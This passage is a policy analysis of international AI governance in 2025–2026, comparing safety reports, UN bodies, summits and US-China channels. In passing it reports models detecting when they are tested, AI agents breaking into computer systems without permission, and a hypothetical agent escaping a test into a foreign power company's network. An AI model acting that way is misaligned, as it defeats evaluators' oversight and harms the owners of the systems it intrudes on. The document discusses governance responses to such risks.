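The Safety Report is much more detailed than the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. BISI (2026), a British think tank, counts 1,451 references in it. The Panel's reference list runs to 386 and includes several duplicates, another sign of how quickly its members had to work. The Safety Report's team began planning in February 2025 and had about a year. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, commented on a full draft. The companies' comments can catch technical mistakes, but they also give developers a chance to argue for kinder wording, though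 the writers decided what to accept.

Government backing has changed between editions. The UK government named the United States and China among the 30 countries that put forward experts for the first edition. The 2026 list still includes China but not the United States.

### Duplication, confirmation or division of labour?

The UN denies any duplication. On its FAQ page, it describes the Panel as filling a gap "that no existing body currently addresses" and contrasts it with one-off reports and temporary initiatives. The contrast undersells the Safety Report, which has had an interim version and two full editions. The UN is right, though, that the Panel has a firmer legal basis and a broader subject.

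The two groups duplicated some work. Both reviewed research on AI capabilities, cyberattacks, jobs and human autonomy, and both found that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Both also built their case around an "evidence dilemma". In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July, the Panel said that over a billion people used conversational AI weekly. The figures are compatible, but two teams had to find and check them.

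Tanner and colleagues report that experts saw the two reports as part of a convergence between forums. This agreement is weak evidence that the Safety Report's main concerns are correct, because the two groups were not very independent. Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are among at least four people who contributed to both reports. Mila says that several other members of its community also helped with the UN report, and the teams read much of the same research. The agreement does show that a wider group of scientists, from more countries, could accept the Safety Report's main concerns.

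The 2026 reports are best described as a division of labour, which was partly deliberate. The first Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these as separate topics in 2026, partly to complement the UN Panel. They used the space for subjects such as models that anyone can download, and for scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The Panel covered farming, education, culture and democracy, which matter more to many UN member states. So far, only the Safety Report has dropped topics to reduce overlap, and the Panel still assesses frontier AI along with its other subjects.

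The two institutions adjusted to each other without an order from above, which is roughly what Keohane and Victor would hope to see in a regime complex. This may have been unusually easy because Bengio chaired one group and was about to co-chair the other, a link that most overlapping forums lack.

### What a merger would change

Merging the reports would save money and scientists' time. Governments would get one document and one set of figures, so ministers would have less chance to quote whichever report suited them. The Safety Report would gain a mandate from all UN members, including the many that had no part in nominating its advisers. The Panel would gain a more experienced team and a much more thorough review process.

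Governments would also lose the chance to compare a cautious consensus with a more detailed assessment, which is particularly useful if the two start to differ. The Panel's forty members have to reach broad agreement, and Ressa told reporters in the United Nations briefing that this pushes a group towards the centre, with the most contested findings needing the most negotiation. A smaller team under one chair can give more space to a serious risk on which the evidence is still limited.

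A merged report under the Panel's current mandate would also have to leave out military AI. The Safety Report has a full section on biological and chemical weapons, and its writers would have to decide which parts of that research they could still use. Because the field changes every month, an annual report on a UN deadline might suit it less well than two reports five months apart.

A merger would also risk losing both at once. The Safety Report depends heavily on British support, and the Panel depends on donors and on the coming review of the Compact. Now, if one closes, governments still have the other. The two teams could make much of the same saving without merging by sharing their data and agreeing on who covers which subject. That would also leave the Panel free to disagree with the Safety Report, although any disagreement would be more convincing if fewer people worked on both.

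## Can any forum work without the United States and China?

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had no adviser from the US government. Scientists can write such a report without a government's help because most of the research they review is public. Rules on how companies test or release frontier models depend more on the US and Chinese governments, since nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese.

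Some people therefore think the choice between the summits and the UN matters little, because almost any venue would work if the United States and China agreed, and none would work without their agreement. Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised came close to this view. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the two countries first cooperated on specific issues.

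A company has to obey a government only if it operates in that government's territory or needs its market. Neither a summit nor the UN General Assembly can order the United States or China to restrain its own companies. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but both countries are permanent members and either can veto its decisions.

However, the American record suggests that the choice of forum matters, because a government may respond differently to similar requests in different forums.

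### The American position since 2024

The United States used to lead the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China among the co-sponsors. That December, as president of the Security Council, it made AI the subject of one of its main events, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the Americans for their leadership on AI governance.

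The tone changed with the Trump administration. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. He was open to international rules that helped the industry grow. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement.

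The United States let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke at a Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had convened. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, described his message as a polite but firm refusal to let the UN dictate American policy.

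In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate objected that the Panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The margin was large, but 72 member states did not vote, so the result does not show worldwide opposition to the American position.

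Later that month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

These two decisions are the best evidence that the forum matters. The same administration accepted the declaration and opposed the Panel within the same month. Neither placed many demands on anyone, and if anything the declaration placed more, since the Panel makes no recommendations. The administration probably treated them differently because the Panel belongs to the UN and will keep producing reports, while a summit declaration creates no lasting institution. But a summit doesn't guarantee American support, as the Paris statement showed.

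In July the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, to the first Global Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, she talked about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Washington seems to have preferred a modest presence to staying away. Two Americans also serve on the Panel, which their government voted against.

There is a serious case for the American position. A government that answers to its own voters has good reason to be wary of giving authority over a leading industry to a body in which authoritarian states have equal votes. The US also has more to lose than most countries from rules that slow development. But the administration is willing to control AI companies itself, and its present objection is mainly to sharing that control with other countries. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026. An executive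 order that June set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, though it expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. An American president who wanted an international testing scheme would already have some of the machinery for it.

### China's support for the UN, and for its own organisation

China has consistently asked for the UN to have a bigger role in AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China later voted for the Panel's members.

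China risks little by taking this position. Developing countries have a large majority in the Assembly, and China often works with them as a bloc. The UN bodies on AI cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory or delay a Chinese model, and as long as the United States opposes anything stronger, China can support global governance without finding out what it would have to give up. China's actions outside the UN give some reason to doubt its commitment. It is not in the network of testing institutes, and no Chinese company reports under the Hiroshima framework. But the network was never open to every country and the framework came from the G7, so it is hard to say that China refused to take part, and nobody has yet proposed a serious verification scheme to both governments.

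China is meanwhile setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the summit of APEC, the group of Asia-Pacific economies, where the US skipped the leaders' session. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

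Chinese officials present WAICO as a way for countries to develop their own AI capabilities and close what they call the "intelligence gap". Participants in the July discussion were sceptical. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and the launch was described as an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. Some thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download. The shortage of African members is awkward for WAICO because African countries are among those that most need help developing AI capabilities.

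China can support the UN and also found WAICO without contradiction, since many regional and specialised organisations work alongside the UN. But WAICO gives China another place to promote its ideas if the UN process stalls, and a founder usually has much more influence over an organisation's staff and priorities than one of the UN's 193 members has over the UN's.

### Pax Silica

The United States also has its own group. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including Germany, Argentina and the EU, joined at its Washington summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The US and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth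 approach to AI.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States |
| First announced | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Signatories by summer 2026 | 29 countries | 24, including the EU |
| Main purpose | Cooperation on AI and help with building capacity | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| Form | An international organisation, still being set up | Partnership based on a non-binding declaration |
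| Main criticism in the July discussion | No clear commitments | No public framework or roadmap |

Pax Silica has begun to spend money. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The recipients would build a system to track where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. The system would be useful to shipping companies but has almost nothing to do with whether AI models are safe.

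Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica is a substitute for the summits or the UN, because WAICO leaves out the United States and Pax Silica leaves out China. Several participants in the July discussion also worried that the two groups together would encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

The camps are still fairly loose. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June and two weeks later, in Geneva, proposed shared risk categories and incident reports for every UN member. Britain belongs to Pax Silica and also talks to China. Many members probably care more about assured access to American technology than about taking sides. Several sought assurance of that access after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

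### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a meeting on AI and international security during the General Assembly's busiest week. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The meeting followed several incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems without permission.

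The UN Security Council's job is to maintain international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI was the Council's business. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. A model that helps someone make a weapon is much more directly linked to security than, for example, AI's effects on employment.

Four people from outside government addressed the Council. Yoshua Bengio spoke first about catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The others ran companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Their proposals, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped a good deal:

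- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, along with agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.
- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities.
- Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify what states had promised, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.
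- Delangue wanted companies to share the full records of what their agents do, and more use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries don't hold all the power.

All four companies wanted better incident reporting, but their interests differed on the details. A large company that already has a safety team can meet testing standards more easily, and more openness would suit a company whose business is open models. Their agreement on incident reporting is more convincing because it would embarrass them as well as help them.

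The governments were further apart. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom and urged countries to write rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted the G20 to agree on a single set of global standards. Kratsios replied that concerns about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", but offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners.

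In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 尚 and 谭 (2026) report for Xinhua that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal weight on development and safety. They also report that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted human control over AI, but with each state deciding what that meant at home, and with talks only between governments and by consensus. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarizes the split between the two AI powers as China calling for shared global governance and the United States rejecting international controls.

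The United States and Russia disagree about the UN's role in AI, but both want national governments to keep control of decisions. China might well side with them if a proposal involved foreign inspectors. A treaty with real powers could therefore face three vetoes in the UN Security Council, even though only one of the three countries openly opposes global governance.

The meeting was a briefing and the Council took no decision. But it put the heads of leading AI companies in the same discussion as the permanent members, including China, which few forums other than the AI summits had done. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), while his own government, the United States, was resisting the international cooperation he wanted.

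### The channel for AI incidents

Two days later the United States and China announced an agreement on incidents, but they reached it elsewhere. Xi was in Washington for a state visit from 23 to 25 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that US and Chinese economic officials had already met in New York to discuss early warnings about AI threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned a possible "notification mechanism" before the Security Council met, so the Council meeting can't have produced the idea, though it may have made the announcement more welcome.

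Each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
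| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The texts match on everything important except the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has been promoting "super intelligence" instead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it would matter if an official later argued that an accident with an ordinary model did not count as a "super intelligence" incident.

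A channel like this could be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. In an early call, American officials could explain what had happened and how to stop it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same visit produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would complement such a channel.

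But the wording on the channel does not define an incident, name the offices that would make and answer the call, or set a deadline for opening the line. A government might hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its companies were building. The channel also would not require either country to tell a third about an incident, even if the escaped agent were in a Kenyan hospital's network.

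People draw a comparison with the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. The hotline limited no weapons, but that August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than a hundred countries later joined. This is an encouraging example for those who think the powers should agree first and let others follow, but an AI agreement would be harder to verify. Other countries could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from a great distance, whereas no instrument can detect from abroad that a company has skipped a safety test.

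### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. They still disagreed about AI regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved.

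They did agree on one military principle. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more decisions than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would count as involved. An interview with one side's minister is also weaker evidence than the matching texts from September.

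The United States could not have negotiated this at the Global Dialogue, however enthusiastic it was, because the Dialogue excludes military AI. The Security Council can discuss military AI. On 24 November António Guterres told the Council that connecting AI to nuclear command systems was a recipe for catastrophe, and repeated his call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. In the same speech, covered in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for independent oversight and common baselines for frontier AI, neither of which Trump and Xi had agreed to.

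### Which forums have held both powers?

| Forum | Who represented them | Joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | US vice-president, Chinese vice-minister | Both signed |
| General Assembly, 2024 | Diplomats | Each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers and officials | Only the US signed |
| Paris, 2025 | US vice-president, Chinese vice-premier | Only China signed |
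| General Assembly vote on the Panel, February 2026 | Diplomats | China in favour, US against |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | US science adviser, Chinese officials | Both endorsed the declaration |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | US senior adviser, Chinese officials | Nothing to sign |
| Security Council, September 2026 | US science adviser, Chinese ambassador | Opposing statements |
| Washington and Shenzhen, September and November 2026 | The two presidents | Incident channel, regular talks, a principle on military AI |

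The United States and China have endorsed the same text at two of the four summits, so the table only partly supports what supporters of the summits often say, that they are where both powers meet. The two governments also endorsed the same text twice at the UN in 2024, and in 2025 neither stopped the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN's record looked at least as good as the summits' until the 2026 vote.

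The rank of the American delegate made less difference than one might expect. The United States sent its vice-president to Paris and refused to sign the declaration, then sent a science adviser to New Delhi and endorsed the one agreed there. A senior visitor can make a text easier to agree, but can also use the summit to argue against it publicly.

The presidents' meetings produced the most specific results without a summit series or the UN, which is the best support for the view that consent matters more than the forum. But those results required only two signatures, on subjects where both sides wanted to avoid an accident. Excluding other countries would not necessarily have led Trump and Xi to agree to much more. They had the opportunity in Shenzhen and still disagreed about regulation.

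The choice of forum still affected the outcome. The Trump administration has been more willing to endorse a text that creates no lasting institution than to support a permanent UN body. China could not join most of the smaller groups. The private channel was the easiest option for both countries to accept, but it is the least useful to everyone else. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the small coalitions, the US-China deal and the UN's processes might eventually come together at the UN. As a first step, the two governments could give other countries a short version of any warning from the incident channel that affects them.

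### What other countries can do on their own

Waiting for the United States and China is a poor plan for the other 191 UN members. Chatham House doesn't expect a UN process to bind either country or to compete with Pax Silica or WAICO, but it argues that the other countries can still gain a great deal by making their rules compatible.

Countries could agree on common methods for evaluating AI without the US or China signing anything. Suppose a small company in Ghana sells a medical AI system in five countries. If each country has its own definition of high risk, test and paperwork, the company has to prove the same thing five times. With common methods, it might do so once. Chatham House calls such arrangements "translation keys", because each country could keep its own law and still recognise the others' results. The savings would matter most to smaller developers, since big ones can afford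 the legal work in each country.

Chatham House also recommends coalitions of regulators, companies and researchers for particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes or labelling AI-generated content. Countries in South-East Asia are already working on common rules for digital trade. Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva would give governments a first package by 2027, and Chatham House would add consistent documentation and tests in several languages. These aims are modest enough that they might survive bad relations between the United States and China.

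Pooling computing power is harder. Examples include the EU's AI Continent plan, a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African project to build models in local languages. Such coalitions can produce useful models that the largest companies have little reason to make, but they would not end dependence on the two powers. All the other countries together have 10% of the computing power in the largest clusters, while the United States has seven and a half times as much. They would also still buy most of their advanced chips from American companies.

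Countries with large markets have more power over frontier developers than these figures suggest. The EU can require a company to assess its models' risks before selling them to Europeans, whatever the US government thinks, and a larger group of countries could demand more. A company can also make promises that its government won't, as some developers did in the Paris Call. But a market gives a country power only if the company wants to sell there. A developer could delay a model, or the US government could withhold it, and governments that had come to rely on American AI would soon come under pressure. Conditions on sales also work badly for a model that a company uses only internally.

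The landmine ban is probably the best-known example of a treaty that went ahead without the great powers. The United States, China and Russia never joined, yet the treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks and made the weapon much less acceptable. Several European countries near Russia have recently left it, partly because Russia was never bound. AI is a harder case because most of the governments that might sign a ban on dangerous frontier models have none to give up, whereas more than a hundred countries had landmines.

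The chances of success therefore depend on what a group is trying to do:

| Task | Without the US and China |
|---|---|
| Common tests and paperwork for systems sold in member countries | Works well |
| Skills, local models and shared computing | Works, but on a small scale |
| Preparing hospitals, banks and power companies for AI incidents | Works, though early warnings from the two powers would help a lot |
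| Conditions on frontier models sold in member countries | Works if the market is large enough |
| Limits on how companies train frontier models or use them internally | Very unlikely to work |

Rules that other countries agree on now could also be useful to the United States and China later. American policy went from sponsoring the UN's first AI resolution to voting against its scientific panel in under two years, and it could change again as quickly. Trump's term ends in January 2029, three weeks before the terms of the Panel's first members. A new president who wanted international testing could join much sooner if other governments had already settled the definitions and tried out the methods. Participants in the July discussion agreed that American involvement would improve any multilateral forum's chances. That is a good reason to let the United States join later, but a much weaker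 reason to delay the work until it does.

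## Proposals to reform, link, merge or end the summits

Countries that want to settle definitions and try out testing methods before the United States takes part need a forum for this. They could give the summits a firmer structure, link them to the UN, hold them jointly with the UN, or end the series and hand its tasks to other bodies. Researchers have proposed reforms in some detail, but hardly anyone has set out how the series should end.

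### Reform: a core group, three hosts and a small office

The most complete plan is still the memo Velasco and colleagues published in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks to protect the series' focus on the most advanced AI.

Track 1 would deal only with governing advanced AI, and a fixed group of countries would run it. Criteria for joining could include a country's AI capabilities, its pool of experts, its regulations, and whether it has authority over companies that build the leading models. Those companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public and would include many more countries. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1, so 90 governments would not have to agree on the wording about frontier models.

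The suggested core group has sixteen members: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the EU. All of them were at Bletchley Park. The other thirteen countries there, including every African and Latin American one, would move to the second track. Kenya is the oddest omission, because it belongs to the network of testing institutes and so already takes part in the kind of technical work that Track 1 would discuss.

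Velasco and colleagues propose that only core members host the summits. Core members in a given region would submit bids, the core group would vote, and the winner would have two years to prepare. Applied strictly, these rules would have prevented Switzerland from hosting the 2027 summit, because it is not on their proposed list of core members. Yet they also recommend neutral venues that the major AI powers are willing to visit, and Switzerland fits that description well. Their list was tentative, but any fixed list will probably exclude a few suitable hosts.

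The "troika" of past, present and next hosts would be modelled on the EU, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. A troika might have helped with the Seoul ministers' forgotten promise on risk thresholds, because South Korea would have had a formal role in planning the Paris summit and could have asked for a session on the thresholds. France could still have refused, since each host would keep the final say over what its summit produces.

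One proposal is a small office that would serve every host, with a few permanent staff and a separate team that each host appoints. The office would keep records and follow up on promises. Velasco and colleagues advise against a fully independent secretariat for now, because it would need complex negotiations and steady funding, and some governments might not trust the organisation that housed it. The OECD, for example, has suitable staff, but China is not a member.

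The core group would also meet between the annual summits, bringing ministers and technical experts together to check progress on earlier promises and discuss new research. It could then respond sooner to urgent concerns.

Velasco and colleagues proposed that governments choose the next three hosts within six months and agree on the membership rules and the troika within a year. In their July 2026 update, they found that the series had hosts lined up through 2028 but still relied on informal structures.

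| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two tracks and a core group | Not adopted |
| Choosing hosts two years ahead by a vote | Partly: the Emirates came forward about two years early, but nobody voted |
| Three hosts planning together | Partly: the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit |
| Small permanent office | Not adopted |
| A summit every year | Roughly, though 16 months separate New Delhi and Geneva |
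| Core-group meetings between summits | Not adopted |
| Regular contact with the UN | Informal only |

Hosts have adopted the proposed reforms that require them to give up the least money and control, such as inviting the next host to co-chair. A permanent office would need funding, and a core group would take decisions away from the host.

Nobody has the authority to adopt the whole plan, but Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could start on part of it by themselves. They could lend a few officials each to a joint team, publish a list of every promise made since 2023, and ask the 2029 host to take over the team. This would not require a treaty or an agreement on who belongs in the core group, but the 2029 host could just as easily disband the team.

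Winning support for the core group would be much harder. The many countries that joined the series in New Delhi would be left out of the main negotiations. The United States might also object, because it has been wary of lasting international institutions on AI.

The plan would benefit the leading companies by giving them regular access to the governments that matter most to them. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, but others came from universities, safety organisations and several Chinese institutions, so it would be unfair to call the plan an industry proposal. The memo states that its authors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation.

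### Link: who would speak for the summits?

The "Dialogue of Dialogues" that came out of the first Global Dialogue would leave every forum in place and help them coordinate. It could be a regular meeting where the summit host, the OECD, the G7 presidency and the testing network explain their plans and agree on who does what. This is probably the easiest proposal to accept, because no forum would have to give up any power.

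The summits would be difficult to coordinate with because only the current host can speak for them, and its influence fades after its event. The OECD, by contrast, can send an official who will still be responsible for the same work next year. If Switzerland promised that the summits would leave incident reporting to the OECD, the Emirates could ignore the promise in 2028. Linking the summits to other forums therefore requires some of the continuity that the reformers want.

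Some people expect the UN process to do more than coordinate. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) pointed out that the New Delhi summit had created no means of enforcement, and looked to the Global Dialogue to add measurable indicators and compatible safety frameworks. It said the UN was well placed to propose these because it has the Scientific Panel. The Panel could supply evidence for them, but its mandate doesn't let it recommend policies, so governments or outside groups would have to write the proposals.

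Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, set out a much more ambitious plan before the first Dialogue met. They want governments to use the first two sessions to develop a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a framework with six annexes:

| Annex | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, shared risk categories and rules on what developers disclose |
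| Information integrity | Expectations about authentic content, elections and online platforms |
| Access to infrastructure | Regional centres, shared computing power, multilingual data and a voluntary fund |
| AI in public services | Minimum standards for buying, auditing and supervising government systems |
| Compatible regulation | Common documentation and templates for recognising other countries' checks |
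| Coordination between institutions | A paper comparing a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory |

The annexes would put the priorities of rich and poor countries in the same package. A government that mainly wants computing power might accept common tests for frontier models in return for help getting it. But if governments insisted on adopting all six annexes together, a dispute over online platforms could delay the work on testing. Adopting them one at a time would avoid this but would also remove much of the incentive to compromise.

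Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments brought scattered efforts into a single framework. The climate example is weaker than they suggest because, according to Victor, smaller groups outside the UN helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement.

The timetable already looks unrealistic. The first Dialogue was supposed to settle an agenda and test the main assumptions, but it ended with a broad summary. The new co-chairs have only until May 2027 to prepare the second. Negotiating the annexes would also require the General Assembly to strengthen the Dialogue's mandate or start separate talks.

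The last annex is the easiest to produce and the most relevant to the summits. It would map the existing bodies and compare ways of coordinating them, without committing governments to any approach. Governments could have it ready for the review of the Global Digital Compact in late 2027 and use it to decide what, if anything, a summit host should report to the UN.

### Merge: the trial in Bridgetown

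A full merger would probably turn the yearly summit into a session of the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly would first have to change the rules for the Dialogue, which must meet in Geneva or New York and so could not be held in the Emirates.

A looser version would have a country and the UN host the summit together. The closest thing to a trial was the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, which Guterres hosted with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. 尚 and 谭 report that it drew more than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Before the summit, Global Issues reported that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected. The organisers left out military AI, as at the Global Dialogue.

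allAfrica lists the parts of the AI Risk Management Framework that Guterres proposed there:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put all this into practice.

Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so others could learn from them. He accepted that no single model would suit every country, but thought common terms and comparable evaluations would help them work together.

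Independent oversight is the difficult item. The framework would have no legal force, so an evaluator could examine a frontier model only if the company or its home government agreed. The testing institutes already face this problem, and conducting the evaluation under the UN's name would not solve it.

Guterres wanted the framework within a year, a deadline his successor will inherit. The timing is otherwise quite good, because the year ends in November 2027, when governments will probably be preparing or holding the Compact review. If they have a draft by then, they could adopt it at the review.

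The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, thought the summit had heeded the call that Finland and Norway launched in September, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

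The UN had advertised the summit as being about safety, but much of the work there was about access. Critics of the crowded agenda in New Delhi may see the same thing happening again. Mottley answered that a country that cannot understand and supervise AI cannot protect its people, so safety and inclusion belong together.

The Scientific Panel gave a good example in a brief published the day before. AI models work far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can also be less safe in them. A test in English may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave in Barbados, and local testers could find problems that a laboratory in California would miss. But they could not find out whether that laboratory had lost control of an unreleased model.

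Supporters of a merger also care about how many countries take part. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because it would leave only 52 of the 163 participating countries with earlier experience. At least about 59 countries at the Dialogue had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even if all 30 absent UN members had endorsed it too. He may have been thinking of the Advisory Body's older count of excluded countries. The Dialogue brought in many newcomers, but probably fewer than he claimed.

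Bridgetown is limited evidence for a merger. It had a few hundred participants and no text to negotiate, and it worked much like a host-run summit with the UN as second host. The organisers could move quickly partly because they didn't need 193 governments to agree on anything. A merged summit would lose much of that speed if it followed the UN's usual procedures, but avoiding them would weaken its claim to speak for every country.

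### End: how the nuclear summits closed

Hardly anyone has published a plan for ending the AI summits, but the case for ending them is reasonable. Alanoca and Okolo see a clear shift from safety and governance towards innovation and the promotion of national AI champions. If the summits have mostly become showcases for the host's industry, little would be lost by closing them. Closing them would also force governments to decide who should do each of the remaining tasks, a decision they can easily put off while another summit is coming.

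The Nuclear Security Summits are the best precedent. President Barack Obama held the first in Washington in 2010 to help keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Around 50 countries attended each time, and the series had no treaty or permanent organisation of its own.

The nuclear summits had a much narrower subject than the AI summits do now, and better follow-up. Governments brought their own promises, nicknamed "house gifts", and reported on them at later summits. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and sent the last of it away shortly before the Seoul summit. Smaller groups of countries also made joint promises, or "gift baskets", without waiting for everyone else.

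At the last summit, leaders adopted five action plans for the bodies that would carry on the work:

| Body | What happened after 2016 |
|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Held ministerial conferences on nuclear security in 2016, 2020 and 2024 |
| United Nations | Continued its work on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists |
| Interpol | Continued to help police forces with nuclear smuggling |
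| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Stopped meeting in 2022, after Russia, one of its two leaders, invaded Ukraine |
| G7-led Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction | Continued to fund security projects |

Senior officials from about 40 countries also formed a contact group that would meet regularly, which kept the people who had prepared the summits in touch.

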